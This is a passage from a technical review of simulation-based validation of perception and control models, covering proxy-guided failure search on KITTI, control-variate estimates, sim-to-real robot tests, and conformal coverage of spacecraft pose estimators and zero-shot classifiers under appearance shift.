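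One of the paper's four tasks tests perception on its own. The target is a perception model's performance on real images from KITTI, a widely used set of recordings made from a car. The proxy uses Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy whose virtual camera follows the real camera's path frame by frame. The failure score depends on how much of the labelled vehicles the model covers. Each scene has a real and a rendered version, so the gap between target and proxy is an appearance shift.

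To predict the target score of an untested scene x, the method looks at a neighbourhood of similar scenes. A surrogate model, in this task a neural network fitted to the target tests so far, predicts the scores of n of these scenes. The proxy supplies scores for the same n scenes and for k others. Let ȳ be the average of the surrogate's predictions, s̄ₙ the average proxy score on the same n scenes, and s̄ₖ the average proxy score on the other k. The corrected prediction is

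μ(x) = ȳ + β(s̄ₖ − s̄ₙ), with β = k/(n + k) · Cov(ŷ, s)/Var(s),

where ŷ and s are the surrogate's prediction and the proxy score for a single scene. Statisticians call s a control variate. The n scenes may happen to be easier or harder than the rest of the neighbourhood, and the difference between the two proxy averages shows by how much.

Suppose the surrogate predicts an average score of 0.47 for 10 scenes. The proxy averages 0.40 on those scenes and 0.50 on 30 others, so the first 10 were probably easier than usual. If Cov(ŷ, s)/Var(s) is 0.8, then β = 30/40 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the corrected prediction is 0.47 + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.53. If the failure threshold γ is 0.5, the correction changes the prediction from a pass to a failure.

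The correction makes the prediction less variable by an amount that depends on ρ, the correlation between ŷ and s:

Var(μ) = Var(ŷ)/n · (1 − ρ² k/(n + k)).

Parashar and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5 on KITTI. A correlation of that size reduces the variance by at most 25%, even with unlimited proxy scores. In their driving-planner task, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the failure regions, which reduces the variance by about 2%.

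### Favouring scenes unlike those already tested

A search guided only by predicted scores can keep returning to the same failures. The method therefore also gives each candidate a diversity score. It sorts the tested scenes into clusters and calculates a weight for each cluster,

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ²/(2lⱼ²)),

where dⱼ is the candidate's distance from the centre of cluster j and lⱼ is the cluster's spread. The probability that the candidate belongs to a new cluster is 1/(1 + Σwⱼ). With a single cluster, this is 50% at its centre and 88% at a distance of two spreads.

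The diversity score is the mutual information between which cluster the candidate belongs to and whether testing it would extend the range of scenes covered so far. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one of these reduces uncertainty about the other. The score is low in the middle of a cluster, because a test there would almost certainly not extend the range, and higher towards the edge.

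Parashar and colleagues' score favours scenes far from earlier tests, as they say, but by their formula it does so only up to a certain distance. The score measures mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty about which cluster a scene belongs to. With one existing cluster, that uncertainty is 0.53 bits for a scene two spreads away but 0.004 bits for one four spreads away, which almost certainly belongs to a new cluster. The most unusual scenes therefore score close to zero. In the team's plots for the driving-planner task, high-scoring scenes lay in unexplored areas, so scenes this extreme may be rare in practice.

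The two scores together determine the next tests, as the acquisition rules do in the runway study. Each round starts with the candidates with the highest diversity scores and keeps those whose corrected prediction is at least γ. The method then divides these into as many groups as there are tests in the batch, runs the scene nearest the centre of each group on the target, and refits the surrogate to all the target results.

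### Results on KITTI

Parashar and colleagues used KITTI to compare the full method with versions missing one or more parts. In the table, spread is their measure of how diverse the failures found are, based on the distances between them.

| Version | Tests scoring at least 0.5 | Tests scoring at least 0.7 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Without grouping in each batch | 22% | 1% | 0.58 |
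| Without the proxy, n surrogate predictions | 17% | 1% | 0.72 |
| Without the proxy, n + k surrogate predictions | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Diversity score only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Without the diversity score | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Without the diversity score or grouping | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

The full method found more failures than either version without the proxy. Removing the diversity score raised the share of failing tests further, to 30% or more, but those failures were more alike. A team that wants examples for retraining might prefer fewer, more varied failures.

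According to the paper, the proxy gives "nearly 70% higher coverage of meaningful failure modes". That figure seems to refer to the share of tests that failed, which rose from 14% to 24%, because the spread was almost the same (0.78 against 0.79).

The results for severe failures are too close to rank the versions. Parashar and colleagues don't report the test budget or the number of repeated runs for KITTI, and they don't compare the method with random testing there. If the budget were 150 tests, the difference between 3% and 1% would be about three tests.

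Reduced variance can't explain the proxy's benefit. Drawing k more surrogate predictions multiplies the variance by n/(n + k), a reduction at least as large as k proxy scores can give. In the numerical example, 30 more surrogate predictions would cut the variance to 25% of its original value, while 30 proxy scores with a correlation of 0.5 would cut it only to 81%. Yet the version with n + k surrogate predictions found the fewest failures of the three. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the proxy captures differences between scenes that the scene description leaves out. This is plausible, but the KITTI comparison has no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to chance.

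A similar comparison on the driving planner did include repeated runs, and the proxy didn't help. With the proxy, 32% of tests failed on average over four runs, compared with 35% without it. The spread was slightly higher with the proxy (0.98 compared with 0.95), but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

### The other three tasks

The driving-planner task uses scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. The proxy plays back a recording that doesn't react to the planner. The target is still a simulation, but the planner's decisions change what happens next. Each run had 170 tests, starting with 20 random ones. The planner failed in 32% of the full method's tests, compared with 21% to 23% for random testing, depending on how severe a failure had to be.

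In another task, a robot arm has to pick up a can. Both target and proxy are simulated, but the target adds visual noise that partly hides the scene. The budget was 70 tests in each of three runs. The method found some scenes where the arm succeeded in the proxy but failed in the target. A search for proxy failures alone would have missed them.

The fourth task is the only one with new physical tests. A four-legged robot had to move at a commanded speed and direction, and it failed if its average error exceeded 0.7. In two runs of 30 tests each, the robot failed 60% of the method's tests, compared with 50% for BAMS, a competing method based on a Gaussian process. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The method also found severe failures, with an error of at least 1.0, in 20% of tests, while BAMS found none. The proxy simulation used a different controller from the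 real robot, so the two differed in more than physics.

KITTI's images are real but come from old recordings. In their review of driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish processing such recordings from running a new physical test. A recording can show whether a model misses a car in the image, but not what would have happened next if the vehicle had braked too late.

### Predictions in place of measurements

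The control-variate correction comes from *Sim2Val* (2025), which uses it to estimate a target's average performance. The n target values are real measurements, each paired with a proxy result for the same scene. If the scenes are drawn at random from the test distribution, the estimate is correct on average, and the tester can calculate a confidence interval with standard formulas. *Sim2Val* also trains a model to predict the target result from the proxy result and features of the scene, which can raise the correlation considerably. It can train this model on other data, which leaves all the pairs available for the estimate.

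Suppose an airline flies 200 randomly chosen approaches and runs the same approaches in a simulator, along with 10,000 further simulated ones. If the correlation between real and simulated results is 0.8, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 537 real approaches. If the correlation is 0.5, that number falls to about 265. Even a badly biased simulator can be used, because its bias appears in the simulated averages for both the 200 approaches and the 10,000, and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

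In Parashar and colleagues' method, the n target values are predictions from the surrogate. The two proxy averages have the same expected value, so the corrected prediction has the same expected value as the surrogate's average. If the surrogate's scores are 0.2 too low throughout a neighbourhood, the corrected prediction will also be about 0.2 too low, however many proxy scores go into it. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the correction doesn't reduce the surrogate's bias, and that the surrogate may well be biased because an adaptive search chose its training data.

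The variance formula therefore measures how precisely the method estimates the surrogate's average, but it gives no confidence guarantee for the target. Setting an upper limit on the target's failure probability would require a separate random sample, as in the braking study.

The spread measure uses only the distances between failures that the search found, so it doesn't account for those the search missed. It can also fall when the search finds more kinds of failure. For example, if scenes lie along a line and the search finds failures at positions 0 and 10, the average squared distance between failures is 100. Finding a third failure at position 5 lowers the average to 50.

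Measuring region recovery would require knowing what share of all failures the search found. This could be calculated for KITTI by running the model on every labelled image. The closest figure in the paper is the surrogate's recall, the share of failing scenes that it predicts as failures. Using the proxy raised recall from 0.18 to 0.49, but the surrogate still missed about half of the failures.

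### Simulated passes that failed on a robot

Recall is also the weak point of *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026), which tested simulated results on a physical robot. The small wheeled robot follows a track marked with coloured tape, and a neural network steers it using images from a front camera. Each test adds random noise to up to ten small circular spots in the image, which together cover less than 10% of the pixels.

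An evolutionary search looks for patterns of spots that change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. It concentrates on the parts of the image that most affect the steering, which it finds with an explanation method called Integrated Gradients. It evaluates every pattern on 51 varied images to avoid patterns that work on only one view. In simulation, 70% of the patterns from a typical run made the robot leave the track, compared with 54% of those from an unguided search.

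Sohail and colleagues chose 60 of the 600 patterns, half of which had caused failures in simulation, and tried each one once on the real robot. Each pattern also had two simulator runs. Comparing every simulator run with the real result gave 120 comparisons:

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Pass in simulation | 28 | 31 |

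The real system failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulator reported a failure, a precision of 0.95. But the simulator detected only 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 0.67. Each real run counts in two comparisons, so the 28 missed failures represent between 14 and 28 separate patterns.

Of the 59 simulated passes, 28 (47%) failed on the real system, which is the most important figure for anyone relying on simulated passes. If the two simulator runs of each pattern usually agreed, this amounts to about 14 of 30 patterns, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 66%. The recall of 0.67 is harder to apply elsewhere because it depends on the mix of patterns the researchers chose. If 70% of the tested patterns had failed in simulation instead of half, the same error rates would have given a recall of 0.82.

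Camera images may not explain all the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the patterns would work on another track. The robot could complete the real track without added noise, so the turns alone didn't cause the failures. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the track from that of the images, the friction or the robot's motors.

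Simulation was still useful for choosing which failures to examine first. Patterns that caused early failures in simulation also tended to cause early failures on the robot, with a correlation of 0.62 between the times to failure.

A failure map made in simulation has the same weakness in the region it marks as safe. Let a be the share of simulated failures that recur on the target, and m the share of simulated passes that fail there, both weighted by the test distribution p. The target's failure probability is

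P_target(F) = a · P_sim(F) + m · (1 − P_sim(F)).

The runway study estimated the failure probability in simulation, P_sim(F), at 0.0058. Suppose the detector also fails on the target system in 95% of the landings where it fails in simulation (a = 0.95), and in 1% of the landings marked safe (m = 0.01). The target's failure probability is then about 0.0155, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the region marked safe. The runway detector's m is probably far below the robot's 47%, since the robot's patterns all came from a search for failures and ordinary landings do not. But the safe region contains over 99% of landings, so even a very small m has a large effect on the target's failure probability.

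Rerunning the simulated failures on the target measures a but gives no information about m. To bound m, the tester has to draw scenes that passed in simulation, at random and in proportion to p, and run the target on them. This is similar to the random check suggested for the runway map.

In the table of robot results, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is about 0.53, so adding runs from a simulator of this quality would reduce the variance of a *Sim2Val* estimate by at most 28%.

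### The same output from different evidence

A model can also give the right answer in simulation for a reason that doesn't apply on a real road. For example, a steering network might follow the lane edges in a real image but react to a pattern in the sky in a synthetic one. If it happened to steer the same way both times, a comparison of outputs would show no difference.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, ran three driving models on 96 real KITTI images and synthetic versions of the same scenes. One model predicts a steering angle, another marks the drivable road, and the third marks lane lines. All three stayed fixed throughout. The researchers trained ten image generators to turn a map of the objects in a scene into a picture in the style of Virtual KITTI.

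To find the evidence behind an output, the method gradually alters the image to move the output by 0.1, while keeping the alteration small. Of the altered images that achieve at least 80% of this shift, it picks the one closest to the original. The places where that image differs most from the original are the ones that count as evidence. Averaging the differences over a 16 by 16 grid gives an evidence map M, and the distance between the real and synthetic maps is

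D = (1/256) Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²,

where the sum runs over the 256 grid cells.

Output agreement was only weakly correlated with D, with rank correlations of +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable road and −0.09 for lane lines. The correlations would be strongly negative if similar outputs meant similar evidence. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, all three were within 0.08 of zero. Excluding three generators that had produced badly distorted images did not strengthen the relationship for the road and lane-line models.

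Part of the weakness may come from the way the study measures evidence. Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second method, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. The two methods' rankings of the image pairs had a correlation of 0.87 for drivable road, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. A noisy measure will correlate weakly with almost anything, so the result for drivable road is the most convincing. Few lane-line outputs agreed closely in the first place, with an average agreement of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match.

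To check that D rises when a model uses different evidence, the researchers added a false cue to each image, a small patch in the top left whose brightness encoded the steering angle. One copy of the steering model learned to rely on the patch, and another learned to ignore it and use the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch to match the original model's prediction. Both copies then scored 0.66 for agreement with the original, so their outputs could not be used to tell which one was using the patch.

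The evidence maps did reveal the difference. For the copy that relied on the patch, 3.5 times as much evidence fell inside the patch as chance would predict, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. The distance D from the original model was also 2.1 times as large. This shows that the method can detect a false cue in the steering model. However, a similar test did not work for the other two models. The patch was also in a part of the image where evidence from the road rarely falls, which may have made it easier to spot.

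Safaei and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three models, ten generators and single-camera scenes. They also warn that a low D doesn't show that a system is safe. They suggest using D to select pairs for human review when the outputs match but the evidence differs. Checking all 96 scenes with every generator and model takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, which is little work compared with collecting new road data.

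For a search like the one on KITTI, a difference in evidence could mean that the correlation between proxy and target changes with the kind of scene. A correlation of 0.5 on ordinary streets might not hold in fog or at night if the model relies on features that the renderer draws differently there. Safaei and colleagues didn't test whether the model is more likely to fail on the real image when the pair has a large D, so it is unclear how well D would identify the simulated passes that a tester should repeat on the target.

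## A spacecraft pose estimator moved from rendered to real images

Some components report an uncertainty with each answer, and that uncertainty can also become wrong when real images replace simulated ones. Spacecraft that service satellites or remove debris need to know their target's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the camera. There are almost no labelled photographs of any given satellite in orbit, so engineers train pose estimators on rendered images. They can use additional rendered images to calculate a region around each estimate that should contain the true pose 90% of the time, a property called conformal coverage. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured how well this coverage holds on real images.

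### Split conformal prediction

The usual way to calculate such a region is split conformal prediction. It starts from a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled images that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates set out the steps. The tester first chooses a score s(z, y), which is larger the worse a possible answer y fits the model's output for image z. For orientation, a natural score is the angle between y and the predicted orientation. She then calculates the score of the true answer for every calibration image and sorts the results. To get coverage of 1 − α, she takes as her threshold q̂ the k-th smallest score, where

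k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The region for a new image contains every answer with a score of at most q̂, which here is a cone around the predicted orientation.

Suppose the errors on ten calibration images, in degrees, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 31. For 80% coverage, k is 9 and the cone extends 15 degrees from the prediction. For 90%, k is 10 and the cone extends 31 degrees. For 95%, k is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the region has to include every possible orientation.

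If the new image comes from the same source as the other ten, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. It exceeds all ten calibration errors with probability 1/11, so the 31-degree cone contains the true orientation with probability 10/11, or 91%. This holds whenever the 11 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, as is the case for independent draws from one distribution.

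Now suppose the new image is a photograph, and the model's errors are three times as large on photographs as on rendered images. The 31-degree cone then contains the truth only if the error on a rendered image would have been below about 10 degrees, as it was for seven of the ten. Coverage falls to roughly 70%, but the cone is still 31 degrees wide, so the output doesn't show the change.

### Coverage on rendered and real images

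Dolgov used SPEED+, a public dataset with about 60,000 rendered images of the Tango spacecraft and 9,531 real photographs of a mockup. Diffuse light imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth in 6,740 of the photographs, and a lamp imitates direct sunlight in the other 2,791. The estimator was ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, with a small added network that outputs the spacecraft's position and orientation.

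Dolgov trained four versions on 28,000 rendered images. Two kept ResNet-50 frozen and trained only the added network, while the other two also retrained ResNet-50's last stage. One version of each kind used augmentation (random changes to the training images). Dolgov trained each version three times with different random seeds, then calibrated every run on 1,000 new rendered images, aiming for 90% coverage with a cone for orientation and a sphere for position.

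On another 1,000 rendered images, coverage was between 87.7% and 91.4%. The lowest figure looks like a slight shortfall, but the draw of calibration images and the draw of test images both add noise. Together they give a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a figure 2.3 points too low is unremarkable among 24 results. The real images gave very different results for orientation:

| Version | Cone, from its centre | Rendered | Diffuse light | Sun lamp |
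|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen, augmented | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Last stage retrained | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage retrained, augmented | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

The version retrained without augmentation had a mean orientation error of 18 degrees on rendered images, 67 degrees under diffuse light and 88 degrees under the sun lamp. Random guessing would average 126 degrees. To contain the true orientation in 90% of the sun lamp images, its cone would have to be five to six times as wide and would cover about 78% of all orientations.

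The frozen versions appear to perform better, but their cones are too wide to steer by. They contain 42% to 56% of all orientations, so random guessing with the same cones would have achieved that much coverage. The retrained versions' cones contain about 1% or less. An even weaker frozen estimator, trained on 4,000 images with cruder features, kept 83% to 85% coverage under the sun lamp, but its cone contained about 80% of all orientations, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the region.

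### Why this is an appearance shift

According to Dolgov, the distances and poses in the real images match those in the rendered ones, so the difference comes from how the scenes look. The renderer shades foil and metal with a quick formula, while the real sun lamp produces mirror-like highlights, hard shadows and light bright enough to saturate the camera's sensor. Saturated pixels make up 2.8% of pixels in the sun lamp images and 0.07% in the rendered ones.

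When Dolgov used one fixed position as the estimate for every image, the average relative error was 0.415 on rendered images and about 0.37 on real ones, which suggests that the distances differ somewhat between the two sets. But a change in distances alone can't explain the loss of coverage. The table shows coverage by distance for the retrained version without augmentation, averaged over its three runs.

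| Region | Under 3.8 m | 3.8–5.3 m | 5.3–6.7 m | 6.7–8.3 m | 8.3 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, orientation cone | 86% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Rendered, sphere of fixed size | 93% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Rendered, error relative to distance | 74% | 92% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Sun lamp, orientation cone | 11% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Sun lamp, sphere of fixed size | 58% | 23% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

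Orientation coverage on rendered images was at least 82% in every distance band, so no mixture of these bands could average below 82%. Under the sun lamp, coverage was 12% or less in every band. This is an appearance shift, because the same scenes produced much larger errors in real light.

Even on rendered images, a region with 90% average coverage was less reliable at some distances than at others. A sphere of fixed size contained the true position for 93% of the nearest targets and 81% of the farthest, because errors in metres grow with distance. Scoring the error relative to distance overcorrected, and coverage of the nearest targets fell to 74%. A tester could calibrate separately for each band of estimated distance, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe for groups in general. That would give 90% coverage in each band on rendered images, but it would not help much under the sun lamp, because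 the retrained estimators placed distant targets much too close there, which would put many images in the wrong band.

### Better predictions with the old threshold

Dolgov's augmentation varied brightness and contrast and added artificial glare, blur and noise. When the last stage was retrained, augmentation lowered the mean orientation error under diffuse light from 67 to 57 degrees, with a similar gain in all three runs. Under the sun lamp, the error fell in two runs and rose in one, so the effect is unclear. When ResNet-50 was frozen, augmentation helped more under the sun lamp than under diffuse light.

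Dolgov suggests that soft changes in brightness are more like diffuse light than like hard shadows and saturated highlights. Further training runs without the blur, noise or glare did not settle the question. Repeating one run on different hardware changed the sun lamp error by 8 degrees, about as much as the effects under study.

The second repair used unlabelled real images. ResNet-50 rescales its internal signals with averages and variances stored during training. Dolgov recalculated these for the last stage from half of each set of real images and tested the estimator on the other half. The mean error fell by about 5 degrees under diffuse light and 9 under the sun lamp. Orientation coverage rose only to 24–40% and 11–20%, respectively, because the width of the cone was still based on errors on rendered images. Restoring 90% coverage would require a new threshold based on errors like those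 the estimator makes on real images.

### Weighted conformal prediction

If the labelled images come from the wrong distribution, importance weights can sometimes correct the threshold, much as they correct a failure probability. Let w(z) be how likely image z is in deployment, divided by how likely it is in calibration. For a new image z, calibration image i receives the share

w(zᵢ) / (Σ w(zⱼ) + w(z)),

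where the sum runs over the calibration images. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares of that score and all lower ones add up to at least 1 − α.

In the ten-image example, suppose that the three largest errors (12, 15 and 31 degrees) came from distant targets, and that each distant image has three times the weight of a near one. If the new target is also distant, the total weight is 7 + 9 + 3 = 19, for the seven near images, the three distant ones and the new target. Errors up to 15 degrees account for 13/19 of the weight, or 68%, so the threshold for 80% coverage rises from 15 to 31 degrees. All ten errors account for only 84%, so a region with 90% coverage would have to include every orientation.

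As with a failure probability, weighting works only if the two distributions overlap, and large weights reduce precision. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and 1% of the deployment distribution, so its members have a weight of about 21. A worst-case analysis divides the calibration set's size by 21, so 1,000 cases count as 48. Pournaderi shows that for 95% coverage, the tester can instead divide by the average weight of the most heavily weighted 5% of deployment cases. That average is 5.2, so the 1,000 cases count as about 190.

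The distributions of rendered images and photographs barely overlap. Dolgov compared the brightness of individual pixels in the rendered and sun lamp images and found a total variation distance of 0.83, where 1 means no overlap. The distance between the distributions of whole images must be at least as large, because a pixel's brightness is only part of the information in an image. The total variation bound from the braking section could therefore guarantee at most 7% coverage if applied to these images.

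Estimating weights for images is also difficult. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids calculating a weight for each image. It instead fits a threshold that varies from image to image, using labelled images from the calibration source and unlabelled ones from deployment. This works because a weighted average over the calibration distribution equals a plain average over the deployment distribution, which the tester can estimate directly. That equality also needs overlap, so the method can't account for highlights that the renderer never produces.

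### Feedback and translated images

Adaptive conformal inference can be used even when the distributions do not overlap. It widens its regions after one misses the true answer and narrows them after one contains it, so that coverage approaches the target over a long run. This requires the true answer after each prediction, and Dolgov points out that a spacecraft in orbit has no such labels. A laser range sensor might supply them, but avoiding the weight and power draw of such a sensor is a main reason to use a camera. Church and Nikolian (2026) report in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* that the one used to dock the MEV-1 servicing spacecraft weighs at least 12 kilograms and draws about 71 watts.

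In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) change the calibration images instead. An image-translation network learns from unlabelled photographs how the mockup looks in each kind of light, then redraws the rendered images to match. If the translation alters only surfaces and lighting, the spacecraft does not move in the image, so the known pose is still correct.

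Their estimator locates 11 landmarks on the spacecraft. For landmark k it gives a position qₖ and a confidence pₖ. The score of an image is the largest value of

pₖ · |yₖ − qₖ|,

where yₖ is the true position, so a confident error counts for more than an unconfident one. With a threshold of τ, each landmark gets a disk of radius τ/pₖ. The pose region consists of all poses that place every landmark inside its disk. Sometimes no pose does, and the empty region is itself a warning. A silent failure is a region that isn't empty but leaves out the true pose.

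With calibration on ordinary rendered images, up to 43.5% of the real test images were silent failures. Calibrating on translated images reduced that to at most 3.3%, and coverage exceeded the target for targets of 90% or lower. This suggests that the translated images were somewhat harder for the estimator than the real ones, which makes the regions wider than necessary but is safer than making them too narrow.

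There is no proof that translated and real images are exchangeable, so the result depends on how well the translation works. Chenni and colleagues could check the result because SPEED+ has labels for its photographs. A mission would need unlabelled photographs of its own target in similar light to calibrate, and would have no labels to check coverage against.

### Stronger estimators on the same images

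Dolgov worked alone, tested one simple model on one mockup, and calls the model a diagnostic baseline. Other estimators are far more accurate on the same photographs. Church and Nikolian adapted DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model, and trained it only on rendered images. Their model's mean orientation error was 1.17 degrees under diffuse light and 1.56 under the sun lamp, compared with 57 and 84 degrees for Dolgov's best version. The best earlier results they knew of, from the 2023 method EagerNet, were 1.75 and 2.66 degrees.

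Part of the difference comes from the type of model. Dolgov's network outputs the pose directly, while Church and Nikolian's finds landmarks and then solves for the pose geometrically. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) reports that a direct method can match landmark methods when training and test images are alike, but is less accurate on the real images in SPEED+. Church and Nikolian also cropped each image using the spacecraft's true position, and chose some settings by their results on the real test images. When they chose settings on half of those images and tested on the other half, the errors hardly changed.

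They report accuracy, not coverage, and a small error doesn't guarantee good coverage. If an estimator is typically off by 0.3 degrees on rendered images and 1.2 degrees on real ones, a cone calibrated on rendered images will usually not contain the true value. An error of 1.2 degrees might not matter for many manoeuvres, but software that used the cone would still be relying on a wrong coverage figure. Chenni and colleagues' results show that a landmark method can lose coverage too, so the problem isn't limited to Dolgov's simple network.

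All of these studies used the same mockup, and conditions in orbit may be harsher than in the laboratory. According to *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025), the creators of SPEED+ removed images with severe overexposure and glare. Some of the remaining images on which Church and Nikolian's smaller model failed were nearly black or full of glare.

### When the component changes its own inputs

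The poses in SPEED+ are random, as *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) notes, so an error on one image has no effect on the next. In a real approach, the estimated pose helps steer the spacecraft, so it helps determine what the camera captures next. Dolgov's retrained estimators underestimated the distance to faraway targets under the sun lamp. A spacecraft that braked in response would stay far from its target, at distances where the true position almost never fell within the estimators' stated region.

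Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. Their robot walks through rooms full of chairs and uses a model to draw three-dimensional boxes around obstacles. They enlarge the boxes by a calibrated margin so that they contain each whole obstacle. If they calibrated the margin on positions the robot visited with the original boxes, the larger boxes would then send it along different paths, where it would see the chairs from positions that the calibration didn't represent.

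They solve this by giving each room one score, the smallest margin that makes the boxes contain every obstacle from every position in the room. If three positions need margins of 5, 12 and 30 centimetres, the room's score is 30. The threshold comes from the ranked scores of the calibration rooms, so the exchangeable units are now rooms instead of images. In a new room whose score is below the threshold, the boxes are large enough wherever the robot goes, so its choice of path can't invalidate the guarantee.

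An average over positions would be much weaker. Suppose every room has 50 positions, and the boxes are too small from five of them. Coverage averaged over positions is 90%, but a robot that passes through 20 of the positions at random has about a 7% chance of avoiding all five. Dixit and colleagues tested both kinds of calibration in 100 new simulated rooms. Calibration by averages exceeded the permitted rate of missed obstacles at every level they tried, while calibration by whole rooms always stayed below it.

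Their guarantee is also stricter than the ordinary conformal one, because it holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration rooms instead of only on average. For 90% coverage with 400 rooms, this raises the threshold from the 361st smallest score to about the 374th.

The worst position in each room determines the room's score, so the margins can be large. The robot compensates by combining views. The boxes contain the obstacles from every position, so the overlap between boxes from different positions contains them too. The robot marks only this overlap as occupied, and it shrinks as the robot moves. If the planner avoids this space, the limit on missed obstacles also limits the probability of a collision. In simulation and in trials with a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of real chairs, the method improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives, though the robot completed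 somewhat fewer tasks.

The method assumes that obstacles don't move and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. In practice it checks only a fixed sample of positions, because a room has infinitely many. If the rooms' appearance changes, the guarantee no longer holds, for the same reason as Dolgov's.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) takes a less demanding approach to a similar problem, in which a controller relies on predicted movements instead of images. It divides the possible states into regions and calibrates an error bound for each. The bounds allow for the controller visiting different states within a region than those in the calibration data. The method assumes that the errors in a given state stay the same, which an appearance shift would violate.

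For the spacecraft, the equivalent of a room would be a whole approach to a given target in given light, scored by the largest pose error from any viewpoint on the way. The 9,531 real photographs in SPEED+ show one mockup in two kinds of light, so they cover only two environments. A finite region with 90% coverage requires at least nine environments, and the 99% condition that Dixit and colleagues use raises the minimum to 44.

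## Zero-shot classifiers whose average coverage hides failing classes

The retrained pose estimators lost so much coverage under the sun lamp that a few dozen labelled photographs would have revealed the loss. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) describes a loss that is much harder to notice. In its audit of image classifiers, average coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, but coverage for some classes fell to zero.

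The audit compares CLIP, the model behind AdaVision's image search, with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on different data, and SigLIP, a later model with a different training method. All three are zero-shot classifiers, so they work without training on the specific categories. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a broom", and the classifier chooses the text whose vector best matches the image's vector. Sharma and Dutta used the 1,000 ImageNet categories and added split conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels.

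Their main score for a label is the probability the classifier gives it, plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it. Suppose the classifier gives a drawing of a broom probabilities of 0.50 for mop, 0.30 for paintbrush and 0.12 for broom. The score for broom is 0.92, so the set includes broom if the threshold is at least 0.92. A less confident classifier spreads its probability over more labels, which makes the set larger.

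Sharma and Dutta chose the threshold for 90% coverage on 25,000 ordinary photographs. They then applied it unchanged to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes. The classes occur in the same proportions, so this is an appearance shift. Average coverage was about 86% for all three classifiers. CLIP's average set grew from 11.5 to 26.7 labels, which made up for much of its lost accuracy. In the worst class, however, the sets almost never contained the right label.

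### The floor expected from chance

The worst of 1,000 classes will show low coverage even if no class is failing. Suppose every class has a true coverage of 90%, and a tester measures each one on 50 drawings. A class has five misses on average, but about one class in 1,000 has 13 or more by chance. The worst class will typically show a coverage of about 74%.

To allow for this, Sharma and Dutta simulate a classifier with 90% coverage in every class. For each class, they draw the number of hits from a binomial distribution, using the class's actual number of test images, and divide the hits by the number of images to get the simulated coverage. They record the lowest coverage across classes and repeat the simulation 10,000 times. The floor is the 2.5th percentile of these lowest coverages. With 50 images per class, the floor is 0.70, so a class falls below it with 34 hits or fewer. A class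 with a true coverage of 90% has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of this.

On ImageNet-Sketch, each classifier had 10% to 12% of classes below the floor, or at least 100 classes. If the shift had lowered coverage evenly to 0.86 in every class, only about one class would have been below the floor, so the loss must be concentrated in certain classes. The paper also reports that 41% to 44% of classes scored below 0.90, but this is weaker evidence because chance alone would put about 38% there.

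With fewer images per class, the floor drops and the test detects fewer failing classes. At ten images per class, the floor would be 0.40, and a class with a true coverage of 0.60 would fall below it only about 5% of the time, compared with 90% at 50 images. Sharma and Dutta therefore rely mainly on ImageNet-Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions with about 150 images per class. On ImageNet-R the floor is 0.79, and 1% to 7% of classes were below it.

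### How the average hides a failing group

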